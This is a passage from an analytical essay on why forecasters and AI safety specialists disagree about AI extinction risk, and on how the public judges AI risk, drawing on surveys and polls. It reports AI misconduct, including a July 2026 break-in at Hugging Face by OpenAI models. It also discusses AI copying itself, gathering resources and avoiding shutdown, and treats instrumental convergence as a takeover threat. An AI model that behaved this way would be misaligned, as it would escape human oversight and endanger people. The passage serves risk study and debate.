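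Any of several events besides the break-in could have changed researchers' minds. Within about three months, OpenAI also released a powerful new model and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Coxon resigned, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were open to slowing down. AI Impacts last collected answers in 2024, before these events, and the Cybernews poll has no earlier round to compare with, so neither can show whether researchers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute is better placed to find out. In late spring 2026, before the break-in, it asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and it could ask the same people again.

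## Why do sceptical forecasters and worried specialists fail to persuade each other?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The participants spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

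The forecasts that can now be checked don't show which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 scored questions with that person's estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. This is weak evidence, because the scored questions about AI concerned test results and similar indicators, not harm. The people most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's announcement. Where they agreed, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100.

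Sceptical forecasters and worried specialists may disagree partly because some people find the end of the world easier to believe in than others do, whatever the cause. The institute says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. But a reader's comment gives their estimates of extinction from nuclear war as 0.55% and 0.074%, so the experts' figure was between seven and eight times as high, as it was for AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This doesn't show whose estimates are wrong.

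### Eight weeks of argument

The participants may have failed to persuade each other because they had not argued properly. They had dozens of other questions to answer, and the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction before. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, with moderators, to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

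Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not show how far apart typical experts and forecasters are.

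Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI took power and left most people alive would not count.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
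|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The sceptics' median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

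The two sides also seem to have understood each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants met in pairs on video calls every two weeks and had to summarise each other's views. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other group had written for itself. Field found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research worried least, but lack of knowledge can't explain these sceptics' views, because they had read the case for concern and questioned DeepMind specialists about it. Each side may still have been able to repeat the other's arguments without grasping why the other side found them convincing.

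### Slow change or a more intelligent rival

The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly. New technology takes longer to build than its inventors expect, and longer still to spread. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and killing everyone would be extremely hard, since people live in remote places and would fight back once an AI began to do harm. An AI would also need a motive. One sceptic pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. An AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and the sceptics saw no good reason to think it would have one of the few that require human extinction.

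The concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species. When humans arrived on new continents, many of the large mammals there died out. An AI far more capable than people could likewise drive them extinct without hating them. Almost any goal could give it reason to take the land and energy that people live on, or to remove people because they could switch it off, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Nobody yet knows how to give such a system reliably safe goals, and competition encourages companies to build it anyway. On this view, the burden is on the optimists to explain how humanity would stay in charge.

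Members of both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for so long, while the worried specialists thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

A base rate depends on which past events are counted. A simple rule for estimating the chance of an event that has occurred $s$ times in $n$ trials, devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

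$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose that each century of human existence is a trial. Over 300,000 years there have been 3,000 trials and no extinctions, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03% per century. But none of those centuries contained machines more intelligent than people. If only centuries with such machines count, there have been no trials, and the rule gives one half, which only reflects a lack of evidence. Counting mammal extinctions provides cases, but forecasters must then decide which species to include, since many survived the arrival of humans. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often species had died out.

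An argument with several steps has a different weakness. Each step can be likely while the whole is not. If extinction requires five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Many of the sceptics reasoned this way, and three named the length of the chain as their main disagreement with the other group. But the result depends heavily on how many steps someone divides the story into. If she splits the same events into ten steps and again gives each one 80%, her answer falls to 11%, although the danger hasn't changed. The later steps may also be more than 80% likely, because an AI capable enough to take the first four would probably find the fifth easier.

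Having several routes to the same disaster also raises its overall probability. If two independent chains each have a 33% chance of ending in extinction, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.67², or about 55%. One concerned participant observed that the multiplication can also be applied to survival. If survival requires five safeguards to hold, each with an 80% chance, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving and a 67% chance of disaster. Each side multiplies the chances of the steps needed to depart from the outcome it treats as normal, which is safety for one and disaster for the other, so the same method can lead them to opposite conclusions.

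### Questions that could narrow the gap

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 37 questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by the end of 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe if that event happened.

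The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
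| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two now differ by 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake barely moves, and they differ by about 30 points. If evaluators find nothing, they differ by about 19. Weighting these by a compromise between the two people's forecasts, a 22% chance of a finding, gives

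$$0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2 \approx 21.6$$

So the best question in the study should bring this pair closer by only about one percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at about 5%. And it would come from several quiet years reassuring Yael, not from an alarming discovery that won over Blake. (The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance.)

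People who expect to change their estimates only slightly aren't necessarily stubborn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. If she thought there was a 20% chance that she would raise her estimate to 1%, her present estimate would have to be at least 0.2%, twice what she says it is. She can give that change at most a 10% chance. If both sides expected a single question to settle the matter, their estimates would already be closer.

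Agreeing on the facts would not always have brought the two groups closer. Participants forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which would be a sign that AI had transformed it. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. But participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

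### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and average wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

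| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

(The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than 30% because a different person can be in the middle each time.)

The Forecasting Research Institute emphasises that the two groups disagree about timing. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

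Widening the list of harms narrowed the gap between the groups at least as much as lengthening the period did. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the whole list of harms before 2100, it was less than five times as high, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced this to 1.3 times. The groups also had different disasters in mind, so a sceptic and a worried specialist who both put the risk at "about a third" may be worried about different outcomes. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, against the sceptics' 0.02%. For people misusing AI in ways that badly reduced wellbeing, the sceptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%.

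### Biases alleged against people who warn

Bias is another possible explanation for the gap, since arguments and facts explain so little of it. The most common charge against people who warn about AI is that pessimists choose to become experts on catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that someone too pessimistic about disasters is especially likely to study them, and that her work may never correct her, because disasters don't happen on a schedule. It notes that the tournament participants' beliefs were correlated even across seemingly unrelated risks, and finds no similar reason to expect people who are too optimistic about catastrophe to do well in forecasting tournaments.

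Some evidence suggests that the tournament drew experts who were more worried about AI than most. About 42% of its experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and treats AI catastrophe as a leading concern. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a broader group of experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, which is lower than the concerned participants' figures, although the 2023 study used a different date and event. None of this shows that the worried experts are wrong, since people may study a danger because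 they have good reason to fear it, or come to fear it because of what they learn.

Optimists should also do well in forecasting tournaments, because the scoring barely penalises them for ignoring rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a true 1% chance of happening this year. A forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, where lower is better, and one who says 0% has an expected score of 0.0100. In 99 years out of 100, the forecaster who said 0% scores better. In one large forecasting project, the average question was open for only 214 days. A person can therefore become a superforecaster while consistently underrating rare disasters. The tournament's own results fit this worry, since a rule that always predicted no change did at least as well as individual participants. Todd also found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress, so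 their method may suit elections much better than AI.

Funding is another reason for suspicion. Open Philanthropy funds much of the work on AI catastrophe, paid for the 2023 study, and recommended some of the concerned participants. Its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe, if one occurred. People whose careers depend on such a funder might hesitate to conclude that the danger is small. But the same money also paid the sceptics by the hour, and the study gave their case prominence, which a funder seeking to raise alarm is unlikely to have wanted. Nobody has tested whether a grant changes a researcher's estimate. The sceptics also have an interest in the answer, because superforecasters' reputations rest on methods that extinction by AI would discredit.

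Deference to peers is better documented, and it affects both groups. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the one that would most change the median sceptic's mind was whether superforecasters would become worried. If superforecasters' median estimate of the risk reached 5%, the sceptics' median would rise to 1%. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the group's median would fall to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, since people whose judgement you trust would probably change their minds only because of new evidence. But if every superforecaster waits for the others to become worried, new evidence could take a long time to have any effect.

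The sceptics gave less weight to the other side's views than the concerned group did. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result would not affect their estimates at all, whereas the concerned group would give some weight to a change in superforecasters' views. One sceptic explained that alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if their arguments were unconvincing now, a later change in their views need not matter. That is a fair reply, though a worried specialist could say the same about superforecasters.

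Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other participants' long-range risk estimates, as one would expect of people who talk mostly to those who agree with them. The same believers made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that suits them when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. The pattern could also arise without bias, since anyone who thinks the danger will begin when AI greatly surpasses humans should make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100.

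The charge that warnings come from vivid stories and science fiction has the least direct evidence. Added detail can make an event seem more likely, as it did for the analysts who considered a Soviet invasion of Poland, so a dramatic account of an AI takeover could well inflate people's estimates. But nobody in the 2023 study measured the influence of stories. Sceptics accused the other side of inventing "doom-loop scenarios", but also objected that it had no concrete account of how everyone would die. One concerned participant, who put the risk at around 60%, said this figure didn't depend on any particular chain of events. Sceptics have their own memorable stories too. One cited the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 as a warning against alarm. A fair test would ask a random half of each group to estimate the total risk and the other half to estimate the risk from each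 of several described scenarios. If the scenario estimates added up to much more than the total, description alone would be raising them.

### What events since 2023 should have changed

The 2023 participants said how various events would affect their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100, and some of those events have now happened or come close. The table gives each group's median forecast for each event, followed by its median estimate of catastrophe if the event did or did not happen.

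| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk with / without | Concerned: chance of event | Risk with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |
| AI forecasts more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 33% | 26% / 21% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 18% |
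| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32% |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to meet the first condition, yet by both groups' own account it should hardly have affected them. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned participants did, but neither group had based its estimate of the danger on what AI could do in mathematics.

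Better forecasting by AI should have changed sceptics' estimates a little more. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. If they still do so in the comparison the study set for 2030, the median sceptic should double their estimate, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which was closer to what the sceptics had asked for. The study listed autonomous hacking as an example of power-seeking. But the third question also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the AI, and ending a test might not count. The break-in also doesn't by itself settle the question about evaluators, which requires a finding that AI can do all three things. It should still have made the sceptics think such a finding more likely than 1%.

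Paul Christiano's recent warning about a loss of control is probably the most important sign for the concerned group. He is one of the five alignment researchers in the last question, so his warning makes it less likely that three of them will halve their estimates by 2030. If fewer than three do, the concerned group's median should rise to about 32%, while the sceptics' should stay the same.

Taken at face value, these answers imply that both groups should be somewhat more worried than in 2023 and still very far apart, but people are not good at predicting their own reactions. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes estimating the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two deadly or costly disasters, their median answer was 37%. When they spent an hour on the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate if the disasters never happened. They also expected new policies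 to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered them because of new interest in policy. The organisers could learn more by asking the same 22 people again.

AI systems might eventually act as a third party in this dispute. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading models forecast catastrophic risks. These models have no careers to protect, but they learned from text written by both sides. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute found about a year ago that AI did much worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and the search for cruxes depends on such questions.

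### What the gap changes in practice

Low estimates of extinction still imply a large expected loss. With 8.3 billion people alive, the sceptics' final median of 0.12% gives

$$0.0012 \times 8.3 \text{ billion} \approx 10 \text{ million lives}$$

This is an average over possible futures, not a prediction that ten million people will die. The sceptics see a 99.88% chance that no such catastrophe will happen this century. The calculation also leaves out disasters that humanity would survive. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the concerned group's median was 32%. The sceptics' 1% alone implies an expected loss of at least 50 million lives. Several sceptics disliked their label for this reason. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such a disaster should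 lead to the same policy.

The size of the risk still affects how much it is worth paying to reduce it. Suppose a safety measure would remove one-hundredth of the risk, and a government will spend up to $1 million to save a life. On the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, the measure saves about 100,000 lives on average and is worth up to $100 billion. On the concerned group's 20%, it saves about 16.6 million lives and is worth up to $16.6 trillion. If the measure costs $1 trillion, only the concerned group should support it, but if it costs $10 billion, both groups should, so even the sceptics' estimate doesn't justify doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reposted their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, would reject both calculations.

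The two sides probably also disagree about how much a costly measure would achieve. The study asked about an enforced international halt, lasting at least six months, to research on more capable AI. The concerned group's median estimate of the danger would be 9% if the halt happened and about 22% if it didn't. The sceptics' would be 0.09% with a halt and 0.10% without one. These figures partly reflect what a halt would show about the world, since governments that could agree on one would probably be handling AI well in other ways. Even so, a worried specialist who proposes a halt is asking the sceptic to accept a much higher estimate of the danger and, probably, of how far a halt would reduce it.

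## What do members of the public misjudge about AI risk, and why?

Few people have followed the argument between forecasters and safety specialists, but most have an opinion about whether AI is dangerous. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely five predictions about AI were to "come true at some point in the future". Yahoo/YouGov (2025) gives the answers:

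| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
| AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

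A majority called each prediction likely, although some of the predictions hardly fit together. Since 61% thought AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it would become too intellectually advanced to control, at least 24% (61 + 63 − 100) called both likely. Some were probably agreeing with whatever they read, and others may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". Respondents also had no "not sure" option, though 13% chose one when YouGov asked about AI's overall effect on humanity. If 13% had chosen "not sure" here, in equal proportion from both sides, the 53% would have been 46%.

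Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after researchers from Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

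These three results rise from 53% to 63% to 73%, but each wording is easier to agree with than the one before. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of destroying humanity would probably not call that likely, but she might well call it a moderate risk and would almost certainly be concerned about it.

Questions that pollsters have repeated word for word are a better guide to whether opinion has changed. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little different from March. YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 it was 36% of 1,110 adults, as MarketingProfs reports. YouGov later found that concern had risen again after March 2025, so the rise began before the warnings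 of September 2026.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives people are offered. Public First gave respondents a choice between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. But all three polls show that few people want companies to go faster. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

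### Slower progress but less hope

If the public were simply too calm about AI, it would expect less progress than experts do and also less harm. It does expect less progress, as its forecasts of test scores show, but it is more pessimistic about the result. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years:

| Expectation | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
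|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

Experts are as worried as the public about AI's effect on relationships, so the public isn't gloomier about everything. Of the three groups, the superforecasters expect the fastest progress on long software tasks and are also the most hopeful. The public's pessimism therefore probably doesn't come from overestimating how quickly AI will improve.

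The gap was much wider in the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which put the same kind of question to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. It found that 56% of the experts and only 17% of the public expected a positive effect over 20 years. The expert figures in the two surveys are almost the same, but the public's figures differ by 25 points. Pew's sample is probably closer to ordinary opinion, because the Forecasting Research Institute's public panellists are unusual in regularly answering questions about AI, and perhaps people who dislike the subject don't join. Pew's experts had written or presented papers at AI conferences, and people who expect a technology to do harm are less likely to make a career of it.

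Some members of the public are more alarmed than almost any specialist. In September, 17% of those polled chose "almost certain". If that means a chance of at least 90%, their estimate is far above the 55% given by the most worried participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts. The 55% covered only the years to 2100, while the poll used the word "eventually", but the longer period explains only part of the difference. The people who saw a "moderate" risk are harder to compare with specialists, since many people would call the median AI researcher's 10% moderate.

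Like most researchers in the Cybernews poll, the public worries more about how people use AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order.

### Believing in a danger and putting it first

Few people name AI as the problem that matters most to them. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters in the November 2026 midterm elections said the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. Extinction ranks low even among worries about technology. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about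 technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that a belief people really held would show up in their behaviour. Its best example is a February 2026 march in London, which drew about 300 people and which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest AI safety protest ever held. The essay also points out that AI was not among the 16 national problems in a March 2026 Gallup survey. This is poor evidence, because respondents could only rate the problems Gallup had listed.

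A low ranking doesn't show that people have misjudged the risk, either. A question about the single most important issue records only first choices, so AI could be every voter's second concern and still score zero. Voters have little reason to vote on AI if the parties seem equally good or bad on it, and the Los Angeles Times reports that few Americans think either party has an advantage. Others may feel that they can't change anything. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters' interviewer that he didn't know where AI would end up and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

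Still, some people probably give extinction less attention than their own beliefs justify. Someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, and who cares about her children's future, has a reason to rank that risk above grocery prices. Psychologists have suggested several reasons why she might not.

### Large numbers and the end of humanity

Scope insensitivity could make a catastrophe that kills everyone feel hardly worse than one that kills thousands. In the best-known experiment, which Yudkowsky describes in his 2008 chapter, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups offered an average of $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so multiplying the number of birds by 100 raised the average offer by only a tenth. People seem to picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and decide how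 much to pay by how that image makes them feel.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied extinction itself in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from the British and American public and British universities. They used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare three outcomes:

- no catastrophe happens;
- a catastrophe kills most people, but humanity recovers;
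- a catastrophe kills everyone.

Schubert and his colleagues used a version that compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Nearly everyone would rank these outcomes in that order, from best to worst, but people disagree about which difference is greater. Parfit thought it was the second, between 80% and 100%, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but fewer than a quarter thought the second difference was greater.

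The researchers then changed the story to find out why. When the catastrophe struck zebras, or sterilised people without killing them, nearly half of the participants thought the second step was greater. Reminding people of the long-term consequences also raised the share, and most people agreed with Parfit when told that any survivors would build a far better world. In the original version, participants apparently thought about the deaths and suffering of people alive at the time and didn't consider the lost future.

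It's hard to call the original answer a mistake, because a person who cares only about people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, can consistently think that the first 80% of deaths is the greater loss. But a short reminder changed many answers, so some participants probably hadn't thought about the future. The scenarios didn't mention AI, so the experiment can't show how people weigh an AI catastrophe. It also can't explain why voters put AI below the economy, because killing 80% of humanity would be far worse than a recession even if the future didn't matter at all.

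Pollsters could directly and cheaply test whether scope insensitivity affects how people judge AI risk. They could tell randomly assigned groups that an AI accident might kill a thousand people, a million or everyone, with one figure for each group, and ask how much tax people would pay to halve the risk. If the answers hardly differed between groups, scope insensitivity would be the likely reason.

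### Distant dangers

A danger can also seem less pressing because it is far away in time or space, would happen to strangers, or may never happen. Psychologists call this psychological distance. In the best-known theory of it, Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people think about distant events more abstractly. In one of their experiments, students who imagined reading a science fiction book in a year described it in general terms, such as broadening one's horizons, while those who imagined reading it the next day described it in concrete terms, such as turning pages. People have less to act on when they think of a danger only in vague terms.

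Many people seem to treat extinction by AI as distant. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53% thought that AI was likely to destroy humanity "at some point in the future", but only 32% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives. So at least 21% of adults thought the destruction of humanity was likely without expecting a mostly negative effect on themselves. Their answers could be consistent, since they may expect to die first. But that suggests they were thinking of a distant event, whereas many of the researchers who gave warnings in September 2026 were talking about the next ten years.

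Age differences also hint that psychological distance reduces concern about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, people under 30 are more worried about the speed of AI development than people of 60 or older, who have less chance of living to see its long-term effects. Young people also have most of their working lives ahead of them, so worry about jobs could explain the difference equally well. Neither comparison is an experiment. To test the effect of distance properly, researchers could give people the same account of an AI disaster, dated either 2030 or 2080 and with the same stated probability, and ask how high a priority the government should give it.

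### Optimism about oneself

People often expect misfortunes to happen to somebody else. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their own chances of 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. They couldn't all be right, because the students' chances can't, on average, be better than the average student's.

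Polls about AI and jobs appear to show the same thing. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans in March 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report, found that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own jobs obsolete. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already reported in its headline that Americans expected job losses but workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear.

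These figures don't establish any bias. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten could correctly predict both that there would be fewer jobs and that they would keep their own. To find a bias, a pollster would have to ask a representative group of workers to estimate the probability that they will lose their own job to AI and the probability that a typical worker will. Without bias, the two average estimates should be about the same.

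The evidence is better on recognising AI-made content, because Yahoo/YouGov asked people about both their own ability and other people's. While 54% were confident that they could tell whether AI or a person had made something online, only 21% were confident that other people could. If most people were as good at this as they believe, they would have reason to be much more confident in one another. And 56% said they had mistaken something made by AI for real. This could matter for fraud and false news, since people who overrate their own judgement may see no need for protection.

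Optimism about oneself helps explain calm about job loss much more than calm about extinction. A worker can believe that she will keep her job while her colleagues lose theirs, but extinction would kill everyone, so she can't expect to be an exception.

### Knowing AI from a free chatbot

Limited information is the simplest explanation for the public's low expectations of AI. Many people have used only a free or older product, and in October 2025, 42% of American adults told YouGov that they had never used a chatbot. A third of the rest, or 19% of all adults, used one frequently or every day. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and caught it inventing facts could reasonably think that AI compares poorly with a scientist. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, 27% of respondents predicted that AI would still be worse than professionals at scientific research in ten years. The Imagining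 the Digital Future Center also found that the public was unsure about AI's effects on human abilities more often than experts were.

Better information may not make people less worried. In the 2024 YouGov poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users are worried about AI. Pew's experts, though, knew far more than the public and were much more hopeful. These comparisons can't separate the effects of knowledge from differences in who seeks it out, and the Rutgers survey also found that what people think they know about AI differs from what they do know. An experimenter could give a random half of a group a month's access to the best AI system available for a fee, then compare the two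 halves' forecasts and worries. Access might well bring people's forecasts of AI capabilities closer to the experts' without making them less worried.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the September warnings feared that people would neglect the harm AI already does. According to SmarterArticles, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. This criticism would make sense if people had a limited capacity for worry, so that fearing extinction more made them worry less about discrimination or fraud.

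Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned participants to read different news headlines. Some read about AI as a possible catastrophe, some about its present effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

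Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. This strengthens the result, because their concern about present harms could have fallen a lot. With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected any substantial drop.

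These survey results can't rule out distraction in politics, though. Reading a few headlines is very different from months of coverage, and an effect on worry measured in an online survey may not last. More importantly, a person can easily worry about two risks at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time, newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited money. Extinction could therefore displace present harms in hearings, news coverage and funding even if readers cared about those harms as much as before. Researchers could test this by counting the hearings, articles and grants each subject receives before and after a burst of warnings.

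### What a probability leaves out

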